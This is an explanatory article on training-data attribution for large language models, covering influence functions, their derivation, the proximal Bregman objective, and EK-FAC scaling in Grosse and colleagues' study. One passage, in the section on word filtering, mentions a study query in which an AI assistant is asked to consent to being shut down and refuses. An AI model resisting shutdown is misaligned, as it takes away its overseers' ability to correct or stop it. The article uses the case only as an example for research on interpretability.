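# Training-data attribution for large language models: why influential sequences are related to the prompt yet individually small in effect

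## What it means to trace an output to training data

Training-data attribution is the study of which pieces of training text made a language model more likely to produce a given output. A language model is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training it to predict how passages of text continue. Researchers use attribution to learn whether a model repeats its training text or generalises from it, to trace the sources of errors, and to determine who might deserve credit for the training text.

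In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) looked for the training texts that had made a 52-billion-parameter model more likely to complete "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington". One text that their method picked out describes how President George Washington proclaimed a day of public thanksgiving in November 1789 and another in 1795. The passage, as printed in the paper, does not state that Washington was the first president. Whether such a text is responsible for the completion depends on what "responsible" means and how it is measured.

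### Probabilities, loss and nats

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training measures the error in this prediction with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. Grosse and colleagues sum this loss over all the tokens of a training text. The gradient of the loss gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change. Each training step computes the gradient on a batch of text and shifts the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction, which makes that text slightly more probable.

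Most of a language model's training data comes from the very large, general corpus used in pretraining. Developers then usually turn the model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets, such as human judgements of which answers are better. Grosse and colleagues traced outputs only to the pretraining corpus. Their results therefore help explain how the model became able to produce a response much more than why a finished assistant gave that response rather than another.

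A query consists of a prompt and a completion, here the unfinished sentence and the name. Attribution tries to explain the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "George" a probability of 0.60 and then gives "Washington" 0.95 after "George". The whole completion has a probability of 0.57, and the natural logarithm of that is about −0.56, measured in nats. A gain of 1 nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72. A gain of 0.01 nat multiplies it by about 1.01, which would raise 0.57 to roughly 0.576.

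### Contribution, support and match

The everyday use of "source" conflates several ways a training text can relate to a query and its completion. A text contributes to the completion if training on it raised the completion's probability. It supports the completion if a reader could learn the answer from it. It matches the query if the two share wording.

Repeating a prompt's wording, containing its answer, and influencing the model's output are different properties of a training sequence. The sentence "The first President of the United States was born in Virginia" repeats the prompt word for word but leaves out the answer. "Washington took office in 1789 as the country's original head of state" gives the answer with almost none of the prompt's wording. The Thanksgiving passage shares a few words with the query and does not contain the answer, yet it scored as influential. Plausibly, the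 model had to predict "George" after "President" in that passage, and learning to do so also helped it complete the query. When Grosse and colleagues broke the score down by token, the highlighted token was often the one just before "George".

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) formally defines these relations. It treats exact match, paraphrase and logical entailment as types of corroborative attribution, which it distinguishes from contributive attribution. A web page can corroborate the answer "George Washington" whichever model gave it, even if the page is not in the training data. Contribution is specific to one model and its training set. It is counterfactual, comparing that model with the one that would have resulted from training on the same data without the text in question.

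Contribution can be defined in two ways. A source contributes in the first sense if the loss on the completion would have been different without it, and in the second if the model would have made a different claim without it. Worledge and colleagues illustrate the second sense with a model that gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. The source contributed if the model would otherwise have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it would have answered "3,475,000 meters", which is the same claim in different units, however much the probability of the original wording had changed. The distinction matters for small effects because existing attribution methods work with the loss. They can therefore register a text that shifts the probability of "George Washington" from 0.57 to 0.576, even though the model would give the same answer without it.

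Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, use "attribution" only for passages that entail a fact and "influence" for passages that change the prediction, whereas much of the field uses "attribution" for both. Many of the passages that their method ranked as most influential on an 8-billion-parameter model did entail the fact. Others only strengthened the model's priors about common names or about the type of answer that fits a given relation. The Thanksgiving passage looks like an example of this second kind.

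Shared wording can also distort the scores of a method meant to measure something else. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, and planted distractors in the training data. A distractor has the exact format of the test question but concerns a different function, so it doesn't help answer the question. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, raise the more general concern that a text may score highly because of a feature that merely accompanies the one under study. A fact also usually has more than one supporting text. Yu and colleagues note that a fact like Marie Curie's birth in Warsaw may appear in dozens of differently worded articles.

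### The leave-one-out effect

The direct way to measure contribution is to remove a text and train again. For a training sequence *z*, the leave-one-out effect on a query is

log *p*(completion | prompt) after training on all the data, minus log *p*(completion | prompt) after training on all the data except *z*.

A positive value means that *z* helped. Grosse and colleagues work with training sequences of 512 tokens and ask how much the log-probability would rise if one more copy of a sequence were added to the training set. To a first approximation, this increase equals the decrease from removing a copy.

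If a model is small enough, researchers can measure a training example's effect by removing it and retraining. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang did this with a simple classifier of handwritten digits, removing single training images and retraining each time. They compared the change in loss on a test image with the change that a gradient-based formula had predicted, and the two agreed closely.

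Computing every leave-one-out effect is infeasible for a large language model. The corpus of Chang and colleagues held 365 million passages, so this would take 365 million pretraining runs. Grosse and colleagues put the cost of one run in the millions of dollars for 2023 models. Even at one million dollars per run, the total would be 365 trillion dollars.

Besides its expense, the leave-one-out effect is hard to measure because training is random. The starting values of the parameters and the order of the texts vary, so two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the leave-one-out effect is highly sensitive to this randomness. If a sequence has an effect of a thousandth of a nat, the ordinary difference between two runs could easily hide it, and detecting it would require averaging over many pairs of runs.

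### Families of method

Researchers have found several ways around the problem, which differ mainly in how much retraining they keep.

Some methods retrain on subsets of the data. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applied the Shapley value, a concept from game theory, to training data. An item's Shapley value is a weighted average of what it adds to every possible subset of the other items. If two texts are identical, removing either one may change nothing, in which case both get a leave-one-out score of zero. The Shapley value also includes the subsets where only one of the two is present. Ghorbani and Zou tested both measures for finding mislabelled examples. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for a logistic regression, but for two other models it was about as good as inspecting examples at random. The computation needed for the Shapley value grows exponentially with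 the number of items, so they could only approximate it by sampling.

*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method based on a similar idea. The method trains many models on random subsets of the training data, records each model's output on the query, and fits a formula that predicts this output from the list of items in the subset. An item's weight in the formula is its estimated contribution. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of a dataset of 50,000 small images. This was feasible because each classifier took only about 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor. The approach is impractical for language models that require a lot of computation to train even once.

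Gradient-based methods don't require retraining. They compute the finished model's gradients on a training sequence and on the query, then compare the two. The sequence gets a positive score if a step that lowers the loss on it would also lower the loss on the query. Simple gradient similarity uses only this comparison, while TracIn sums it over copies of the model from different stages of training. Influence functions, which Grosse and colleagues used, also correct for how strongly each change in the parameters would raise the training loss. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual interpretation of these scores, in which the size shows the strength of the effect and the sign shows whether the sequence reinforces the behaviour or works against it.

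Search methods leave the training process out of account and look for similar text. The standard formula is BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. In the variant that Grosse and colleagues used, each query word that occurs in a text adds

ln((*C* − *c* + 0.5)/(*c* + 0.5) + 1)

to the text's score, where *C* is the number of texts in the corpus and *c* is the number that contain the word. Take a corpus of a million texts. A word that occurs in 990,000 of them, as "the" might, adds about 0.01. A word that occurs in 5,000 of them, as "Washington" might, adds about 5.3. The formula takes no account of word order or of the model, and a travel guide to Washington State would collect the same 5.3 for the name as a life of the president.

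Embedding search depends less on shared vocabulary. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the search ranks texts by how close they are to the query. The numbers can come from a separate network or from the internal representations of the model under study.

Exact-match tools, by contrast, require identical wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Allen Institute for AI that finds stretches of a model's answer that occur verbatim in its training data, some 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The system uses an index that holds every position in the corpus in sorted order, so a lookup works much as it does in a dictionary. It keeps the matches that are long and made of uncommon words, then ranks the surrounding documents by BM25. This takes about four and a half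 seconds for an average answer. Liu and colleagues defend the approach with the heuristic that texts with overlapping wording are likely to be influential, but they also warn users not to read the results as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The warning is the safer guide because the procedure does not test the heuristic.

### Relevant sequences, small effects

Grosse and colleagues ranked millions of training sequences by their estimated contribution to a model's output. For their largest model, the top sequences were often close to the query in topic or theme, but their scores were too small to suggest that the model had got its answer from any one of them. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a plain-language account of the same study, describes the influence of any one sequence as much smaller than the information content of a typical sentence.

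Information content here means negative log-probability, or how surprising a piece of text is. An untrained model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 possible tokens would give any two-token completion a log-probability of about −21.6. Reaching the −0.56 of the invented example takes an improvement of about 21 nats, a good part of which is general knowledge of English. If the Thanksgiving passage were worth 0.01 nat, it would account for about one two-thousandth of that improvement, though this fraction is only a guide to scale because single contributions need not add up neatly. The top-ranked sequences look like the places where the model learned its answer, yet on these estimates it would almost certainly have given the same answer if any one of them had been missing.

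## How an influence function scores a training sequence

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect of a training sequence with a derivative, the rate at which an output changes as the sequence's weight in the training set changes.

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how far a few unusual observations can distort an estimate. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, analysed what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator, a rule that turns data into an estimate. An average is a simple estimator. Suppose 100 numbers average 50, and we add another number, 151. It is 101 above the average, so the first-order estimate of its effect is 101/100, or 1.01. The true effect is 1.00, because there are now 101 numbers to divide by. If 151 had instead been one of the original 100 numbers, still averaging 50, removing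 it would have lowered the average by 1.02, and the first-order estimate would again have been 1.01. The estimate is slightly off in both cases, but it does not require recalculating the average.

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang) introduced this technique to modern machine learning, where the "estimate" is the full set of a model's parameters.

### The derivation

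Let θ stand for all the parameters, and let *L*(*z*, θ) be the loss on a training sequence *z*. Training on *N* sequences seeks the parameters that minimise the average loss:

*J*(θ) = (1/*N*) [*L*(*z*₁, θ) + *L*(*z*₂, θ) + … + *L*(*z*ₙ, θ)], with *n* = *N*.

Let θ₀ be the parameters that minimise *J*(θ). If one sequence *z* gets a small extra weight ε, the objective becomes *J*(θ) + ε *L*(*z*, θ), and the parameters that minimise it depend on ε. The response function θ(ε) gives these parameters, so θ(0) = θ₀.

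The gradient of an objective is zero at its minimum. For every small ε, therefore,

∇*J*(θ(ε)) + ε ∇*L*(*z*, θ(ε)) = 0.

The left side stays at zero as ε changes, so its derivative with respect to ε is zero too. Taking that derivative at ε = 0 gives

*H* θ′(0) + ∇*L*(*z*, θ₀) = 0, and so θ′(0) = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ₀).

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures curvature, or how steeply the training loss rises as the parameters move away from θ₀ in each direction. The step is justified by the implicit function theorem, which guarantees a unique, smooth response function near ε = 0 if *H* is invertible.

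The remaining step goes from the parameters to the query. Let *f*(θ) be the log-probability of the query's completion given its prompt. By the chain rule, *f* changes at the rate ∇*f*(θ₀)ᵀ θ′(0), which means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists of numbers and adding the products. Each sequence has a weight of 1/*N* in the average, so adding one copy of *z* corresponds to ε = 1/*N*. The estimated change in log-probability is

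influence score = −(1/*N*) ∇*f*(θ₀)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ₀).

Removing a copy corresponds to ε = −1/*N*, which gives the same number with the opposite sign.

The minus sign in the formula is there because the loss is a negative log-probability. It disappears if both gradients refer to log-probabilities. Write *q* for the gradient of the query's log-probability and *s* for the gradient of the training sequence's log-probability, which is −∇*L*(*z*, θ₀). Then

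influence score = (1/*N*) *q*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *s*.

A positive score therefore marks a helpful sequence, but not all papers use this sign convention. Koh and Liang differentiate the loss on a test example, so a helpful training example gets a negative score. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses that sign, so a positive score means the model would be less confident if it had been trained without the example.

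Papers also differ in how they scale scores. The 2020 paper standardises its scores across the training set, and Sindlinger and colleagues rescale every gradient to the same length. Both steps make sequences easier to compare, but the resulting scores are no longer in nats, so they can rank training sequences without measuring how much any of them would change a probability.

### The three factors

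The query gradient *q* is the direction in parameter space that raises the completion's log-probability fastest. For the presidential query, a small step along *q* makes "George Washington" more likely after the prompt.

The sequence gradient *s* is the direction in which a training step on that sequence would move the parameters. It is usually short when the model already predicts the sequence well, because little error remains to correct. Koh and Liang show this for logistic regression, a simple classifier, where the influence formula contains the probability the model assigns to the wrong label, so training examples with a high loss count for more. Deng and colleagues report the criticism that influence functions therefore rank confidently predicted examples as uninfluential. These could include examples the model predicts confidently because it learned them thoroughly.

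The inverse curvature *H*⁻¹ converts the push from a sequence into a movement of the parameters. If many training sequences depend on a direction, moving along it makes their predictions worse, so the curvature is high. Dividing by a high curvature makes the movement small. Koh and Liang describe *H*⁻¹ as the "resistance" of the other training points. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) explain in *Steering by Influence* that a score is large when extra weight on an example strengthens the target behaviour and requires relatively little change in what the model already does.

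Koh and Liang showed why the curvature matters with a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. They chose a test image of a 7 and scored the training images with and without the curvature. Without it, every training image of a 7 appeared helpful. This was an artefact of the data, because pixel values are never negative, so multiplying two images pixel by pixel and adding the results can't give a negative number. With the curvature included, many of the training 7s were harmful, because the model treated them as very different from the test image.

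### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has only two parameters, which don't interact. The training loss has a curvature of 100 in the first parameter and 1 in the second. These values include damping, a small added constant explained below. Moving the first parameter by 0.1 from its best value raises the objective by ½ × 100 × 0.1², or 0.5. The same movement in the second parameter raises it by 0.005.

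The query gradient is (1, 1), so increasing either parameter helps the query equally. Sequence A has the gradient (3, 0.1), and sequence B has (0.5, 1).

| Sequence | Gradient | Plain dot product with the query | Curvature-adjusted score, before dividing by *N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0.1) | 3 + 0.1 = 3.1 | 3/100 + 0.1/1 = 0.13 |
| B | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.5/100 + 1/1 = 1.005 |

The plain dot product, which simple gradient similarity uses, ranks A first, but the adjusted score ranks B first by a wide margin. This is because A pushes almost entirely on the first parameter, which the rest of the training data constrains, while B pushes mostly on the second, which can change freely.

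A language model works the same way, except that its billions of parameters interact. The relevant directions are then combinations of many parameters, and *H* also has entries for each pair of parameters.

Dividing by *N*, the number of training sequences, gives the effect of one copy. With a million sequences, B's score is about 0.000001 nats and A's is 0.00000013. These sizes aren't evidence about real models, because the gradients and curvatures here are invented, but the division applies to any model. It shrinks every score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

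### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that only one set of parameters minimises the training loss, that training reached it, and that the Hessian there is invertible. Large neural networks usually violate all three assumptions.

If a model's output depends only on the sum of two parameters, the settings (1, 3) and (2, 2) produce identical predictions, so neither can be the unique optimum. The loss is flat along the line that joins them. A network with more parameters than its data can determine has many such flat directions. The curvature along them is zero, so inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero.

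Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, either to save computation or to avoid overfitting. The average loss still has a slope at the finished parameters, which contradicts the equation at the start of the derivation. The loss may even have negative curvature in some directions. If the second parameter in the example had a curvature of −0.5 instead of 1, B's adjusted score would change from 1.005 to −1.995, and the most helpful sequence would look harmful.

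Koh and Liang dealt with negative curvature by adding a constant, λ, to the curvature in every direction. They tested this on a small image classifier that had not converged. To measure the actual changes in loss, they removed images and continued training from the already trained parameters instead of retraining from scratch. The predicted changes had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes.

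### The proximal Bregman objective

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identified a quantity that the damped formula does approximate well. They call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the response function of a modified objective, built around the finished parameters. Let θ₀ now stand for those parameters, whether or not they minimise the training loss. For an added copy of *z*, the PBRF gives the parameters that minimise the sum of three terms:

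- the Bregman term, (1/*N*) Σ *D*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ⁰), which penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data;
- the loss term, ε *L*(*z*, θ), which rewards a better fit to the extra copy;
- the proximity term, (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖², which penalises changes to the parameters themselves.

In the Bregman term, *y*ᵢ stands for the model's outputs on training sequence *i* under the new parameters, and *y*ᵢ⁰ for its outputs under θ₀. In a language model these are the raw scores from which it computes its probabilities. The function *D* is the Bregman divergence:

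*D*(*y*, *y*⁰) = *L*(*y*) − *L*(*y*⁰) − ∇*L*(*y*⁰)ᵀ (*y* − *y*⁰).

The Bregman divergence measures how far the loss at the new outputs lies above the tangent drawn at the old ones. For the loss that language models use, it depends only on how far the predicted probabilities have moved. Suppose the finished model gives "George" a probability of 0.60 where "George" is the next word in a training sequence. Raising this to 0.70 would lower the ordinary loss from 0.51 to 0.36, but it would raise the Bregman divergence from 0 to about 0.023, provided the other words keep their relative probabilities. Lowering the probability from 0.60 to 0.50 would also raise the divergence, to about 0.020. Bae and colleagues explain that minimizing this term is equivalent to training the model on its own earlier predictions in place of the true next words.

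This replacement solves the problem of unfinished training. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes in its account of the method, the Bregman and proximity terms are never negative and both vanish at the trained parameters. When ε is zero, θ₀ therefore minimises the modified objective exactly, even if training stopped early. The gradient is zero at the starting point, as the derivation requires, and repeating the same steps gives

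influence score = (1/*N*) *q*ᵀ (*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *s*.

The term λ*I*, where *I* is the identity matrix, adds λ to the curvature in every direction. *G* is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which replaces the Hessian. Grosse and colleagues used this formula for their language models, with a compact approximation called EK-FAC in place of *G*.

### The Gauss-Newton Hessian

The ordinary Hessian combines the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs with the curvature of those outputs as a function of the parameters. The Gauss-Newton Hessian keeps only the first kind of curvature. It is the average over the training data of *R*ᵀ *B* *R*, where *R* holds the rate at which each output changes with each parameter, and *B* is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs.

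A model with one parameter shows how the full Hessian and the Gauss-Newton Hessian differ. Let its output be θ², let the correct output be 1, and let the loss be half the squared error. At θ = 0.5, the output is 0.25 and changes at a rate of 2θ = 1. The term from the loss's curvature is this rate squared times the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output, or 1² × 1 = 1. The term from the network's curvature is the slope of the loss with respect to the output times the second derivative of the output with respect to θ, or −0.75 × 2 = −1.5. The full Hessian is the sum of the two terms, −0.5, while the Gauss-Newton Hessian keeps only the first, 1. Using 1 as the second parameter's curvature in the earlier example makes B's score positive again.

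Dropping the network's contribution follows from the modified objective. That contribution is always multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Bregman divergence has zero slope at the present outputs, so the product is zero there.

The usual language-model loss is convex in the outputs, meaning that it never curves downwards, so *G* has no negative curvature in any direction. *G* can still have zero curvature in some directions, but any positive λ removes that problem.

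### Damping

Besides fixing a numerical problem, damping corresponds to the proximity term, so it sets how strongly the objective keeps the parameters near their current values. Bae and colleagues compare this to early stopping because, when the loss is quadratic, the penalty has an effect similar to training the finished model for only a limited number of further steps.

The damping term λ affects both the ranking and the size of the scores, so whether a score is small depends partly on λ. Dixon and colleagues point out that, as λ grows very large, the method reduces to plain gradient similarity. In the two-parameter example, adding another 55 to each curvature puts A narrowly back in first place. It also reduces B's adjusted score nearly fiftyfold, from 1.005 to 0.021, although the model and data are the same.

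No general rule gives the right value of λ. Deng and colleagues note that λ is difficult to tune without a known correct answer, and that too small a value can greatly reduce accuracy. Bae and colleagues found that stronger damping made the calculation a more accurate estimate of the PBRF but moved the PBRF further from ordinary retraining.

### How close the score comes to its new target

Bae and colleagues divided the mismatch between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three are differences between the two quantities:

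- Retraining from scratch can reach a different optimum from retraining that starts at the finished parameters.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- Retraining a partly trained model also continues its training, which changes predictions for reasons unrelated to the missing example.

The other two are errors of calculation. A straight line replaces a curved response, and an approximate method replaces the exact matrix inverse.

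To measure these parts, they trained a range of small models and, for each, removed 20 random training examples one at a time. The three differences in target accounted for most of the mismatch in the neural networks. In a two-layer language model, the continued training contributed the most. In logistic regression, which satisfies the original assumptions, all five parts were small.

They also compared predicted changes in test loss for five networks trained on handwritten digits. The correlation between influence scores and the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, while the correlation with retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. Even when retraining started from the finished parameters, the correlation was only between −0.28 and 0.51. The individual figures are rough because few removals were tested, but the gap is too wide to attribute to chance. The correlation of 0.86 that Koh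 and Liang found for their small classifier was evidently not typical.

The straight-line approximation is most reliable for small changes. When Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the training data, the approximation's error rose sharply. Koh and Liang had left open how to handle larger changes, such as removing all the patients from one hospital, because the method depends on the model not changing too much. One copy among millions of sequences is a very small change, so this error matters less when scoring one sequence than when scoring a large group.

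### What the repaired score can and cannot capture

The repaired score estimates how much the query's log-probability would change if the finished model fitted one more copy of a sequence while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their current values. Deng and colleagues describe this response, called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), as a prediction-constrained version of the leave-one-out effect.

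Bae and colleagues argue that this is often the more useful quantity. Someone looking for mislabelled examples wants to know how the model responds to each example, and the effects of further training obscure that. Their argument is convincing for finding faulty data but weaker for claims about a different training history, such as whether a model would still have answered "George Washington" if it had never seen the Thanksgiving passage. The score helps answer that question only to the extent that a small adjustment at the end of training resembles leaving the passage out from the beginning.

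Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss changes that reorganise the network during training, such as the formation of complex circuits (parts of a network that work together to perform an operation) and large-scale rearrangements of how the model represents information. They tested their approximations against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), but did not test how well the PBRF captures the training processes they wanted to understand.

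The score depends on the parameters at the end of training, so a sequence that mattered only for how the network reached those parameters can score close to zero. For example, texts with many repeated phrases might cause a network to develop a mechanism for copying earlier text. Once the mechanism works, another such text would change little and would probably score close to zero, even though a model trained without any of those texts might never have developed the mechanism.

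## Computing influence in models with billions of parameters

Applying the influence formula to a large language model requires inverting the curvature matrix and computing a gradient for every candidate training sequence, both of which take a lot of computation. Before Grosse and colleagues scaled the method up in 2023, the largest models anyone had analysed with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters.

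The curvature matrix has one row and one column for each parameter, so for a 52-billion-parameter model it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. No computer could store it, and the time to invert it by direct methods grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Computing the gradient for one sequence takes about as much computation as training on it once, so computing gradients for a whole corpus takes about as much as a full pass of training.

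The score (1/*N*) *q*ᵀ(*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹*s* contains one query gradient, *q*, and one sequence gradient, *s*, and the inverse can be multiplied by either first. Starting with *q* makes the inversion more manageable, because (*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹*q* can be computed once, without forming the inverse matrix itself, and then dotted with the gradient of each training sequence.

### LiSSA

Koh and Liang computed the product with LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-order Algorithm. It starts from *r*₀ = *q* and repeats the step

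*r*ⱼ = *q* + (*I* − α(*G̃* + λ*I*)) *r*ⱼ₋₁.

*G̃* estimates the curvature from a small batch of training data, and α is a small constant that keeps the values from growing without limit. Once *r* stops changing, the equation reduces to α(*G* + λ*I*)*r* = *q*, so α*r* is the required product. Each step multiplies the curvature matrix by a single vector. A program can do this without building the matrix, using roughly as much computation as a gradient requires.

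The two-parameter model from the previous section shows why this is slow. Its curvatures are 100 and 1, and the query gradient is (1, 1), so the correct answer is (0.01, 1). With α = 0.01, the first component is correct from the start, but the second reaches only 0.64 after 100 steps and 0.99 after 500. A much larger α would make the first component diverge.

Stopping early therefore understates the contribution of low-curvature directions, much as extra damping does. This could hide the influence of sequences like B in that example, which acted mostly on the second parameter. LiSSA often needs thousands of steps to produce accurate results, and it has to repeat them for every query.

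### K-FAC

Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature, or K-FAC, avoids the iteration by using the structure of a network's layers to replace the curvature with a matrix that is easy to invert. A layer multiplies its input *a*, a list of *M* numbers, by a weight matrix with *P* rows and *M* columns. Let *g* be the gradient with respect to the layer's *P* outputs. For a single token, the gradient with respect to the weights is *g a*ᵀ, so each entry is one input multiplied by one output gradient.

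The exact curvature for the layer is an average of products of these entries, taken over the training data. K-FAC replaces this average of products with a product of averages:

*G*(layer) ≈ *A* ⊗ *S*, where *A* is the average of *a a*ᵀ and *S* is the average of *g g*ᵀ.

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of *A* with that entry times the whole matrix *S*. To estimate *S*, the program samples next tokens from the model's own predictions and treats them as correct. If it used the true next tokens, the average would not equal the Gauss-Newton Hessian.

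The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses. If *V* is the layer's part of the query gradient, arranged as a *P* × *M* matrix, multiplying it by the inverse curvature gives *S*⁻¹ *V* *A*⁻¹. The sizes below are for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, ignoring the constant that many layers add to each output.

| Matrix | Size | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|
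| Weights | 16,384 × 4,096 | 67 million |
| Exact curvature of the layer | 67 million × 67 million | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| *A* | 4,096 × 4,096 | 17 million |
| *S* | 16,384 × 16,384 | 268 million |

K-FAC also treats the layers as independent by setting the curvature between parameters in different layers to zero. The influence score is then a sum over layers, so researchers can see which layers contribute to a sequence's influence. However, the score can be inaccurate for a sequence whose effect depends on several layers changing together, and such a sequence could be missing from the top ranks.

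### The eigenvalue correction

K-FAC replaces an average of products with a product of averages, which can make its estimate very inaccurate. Take a layer with one input and one output. Suppose the input is 2 and the output gradient is 0 on half the tokens, and the input is 0 and the output gradient is 2 on the other half. The average squared input and average squared output gradient are both 2, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as 4. The true value is 0, because the input and the output gradient are never nonzero together. If they were both 2 on the same half of the tokens and 0 on the rest, K-FAC would still give 4, but the true value would be 8.

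The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one. The directions are the eigenvectors of *A* ⊗ *S*. A program can get them cheaply from the eigenvectors of *A* and *S*, which form the columns of two matrices, *Q*(A) and *Q*(S). With *Q* = *Q*(A) ⊗ *Q*(S), the approximation is

*G*(layer) ≈ *Q* Λ *Q*ᵀ,

where Λ is a diagonal matrix. Each diagonal entry is the average squared size of the layer's gradient along one eigenvector. Damping adds λ to each of these entries, so the inverse is easy to compute:

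(*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹*q* ≈ *Q*(Λ + λ*I*)⁻¹*Q*ᵀ*q*.

The correction matters more for language models because the gradient of a training sequence is a sum over its tokens. The curvature would grow in proportion to the number of tokens, *T*, if the tokens' gradients were independent, but in proportion to *T*² if they were identical, which is a 512-fold difference for a 512-token sequence. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the tokens' gradients may be closer to independent along directions related to grammar, and closer to identical along directions related to a passage's overall topic. They computed *A* and *S* as if the tokens were independent, then measured Λ with the full summed gradients.

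They set the damping in each layer to one tenth of the average entry of Λ, and the values they report in nats depend on this choice.

EK-FAC needs a lot of memory. For the layer in the table, *Q*(A), *Q*(S) and Λ together hold 5.25 times as many numbers as the weights. To save memory on the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues split *A* and *S* into two blocks each and ignored the interactions between blocks. On an 810-million-parameter model, this only slightly reduced the agreement with full EK-FAC.

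Grosse and colleagues also scored only the parameters in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. They treated all other parameters as fixed, including those in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. They justify this by noting that MLP layers hold most of the parameters and that earlier work had located factual knowledge there. The restriction is therefore less worrying for a query about George Washington than for behaviour that depends on finding and copying earlier text. A sequence that mainly taught the model which earlier words to attend to could score close to zero.

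### Checking EK-FAC against the PBRF

Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the quantity that the damped formula is meant to approximate. For small networks, they picked a random test example, scored 500 random training examples, and correlated the scores with the changes they got by minimising the proximal Bregman objective directly. They averaged the correlations over ten repeats. The networks included simple ones trained on numerical data and on images of digits and clothing, and a 20-layer network trained on small colour photographs. They then did the same with the 810-million-parameter language model, using five queries.

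In every case, EK-FAC and LiSSA agreed with the PBRF better than the plain dot product of gradients did. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, and it was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries.

The language-model test is weaker than the others for two reasons. The objective is difficult to minimise for a model of that size, so the reference values were only approximate. Also, 500 random sequences are unlikely to include any of the extremely rare ones that top a ranking of millions, so the correlation mostly reflects agreement about ordinary text. Grosse and colleagues did not run the test on the 52-billion-parameter model, for which they also used the coarser version of the curvature.

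Grosse and colleagues compared the top-ranked sequences after scoring 100,000 sequences on the 810-million-parameter model with EK-FAC, which accounts for curvature, and with a plain dot product, which ignores it. One query asked the model to complete "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". At least one of the query's key terms appeared in 36 of the top 50 sequences with EK-FAC, but in only 10 with the dot product. The top-ranked sequence with EK-FAC was an article on Social Security payments that mentions how inflation is measured, while the top-ranked sequence with the dot product was a glossary of terms for damaged cars. Shared words don't prove influence, but together with the PBRF results they suggest that ignoring the curvature ranks unrelated sequences above relevant ones.

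### Filtering candidates by shared words

EK-FAC makes the inverse quick to compute, but it doesn't reduce the number of training gradients. Grosse and colleagues first tried to narrow the search with TF-IDF, the family of word-weighting formulas that includes BM25. For each query, they kept the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with it and computed influence scores only for those.

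This filter selects for the same resemblance that the study set out to measure. The top sequences may share words with the prompt only because the filter removed the ones that didn't. Grosse and colleagues point out a similar problem with comparing queries. Two queries may have different influential sequences because the model learned them from different texts, or because the filter selected different candidates.

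The filter is most likely to remove sequences with an abstract connection to the query. In one query, an AI assistant is asked to consent to being shut down and refuses. When Grosse and colleagues searched unfiltered text for the 52-billion-parameter model, one of the top results was a story about a man close to death in a desert. The story shares few words with the query, so a word filter could easily have removed it.

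### Query batching

The alternative was to search unfiltered text and reuse each training sequence's gradient for many queries. The gradient does not depend on the query, so a program can compute it once, take its dot product with every query's vector, and discard it. Keeping all the query vectors in memory is difficult because each is as large as the part of the model under study.

Grosse and colleagues compressed the query vectors by replacing each layer's part, which is a matrix, with a low-rank approximation, the product of two thin matrices. At rank 32, a 16,384 × 4,096 matrix can be stored as about 655,000 numbers instead of 67 million. This let them hold hundreds of queries in memory, and it barely changed the scores on the 52-billion-parameter model. A sequence whose influence depends on the discarded part of the query vector would score too low, but the small change in scores suggests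 that this is a minor problem.

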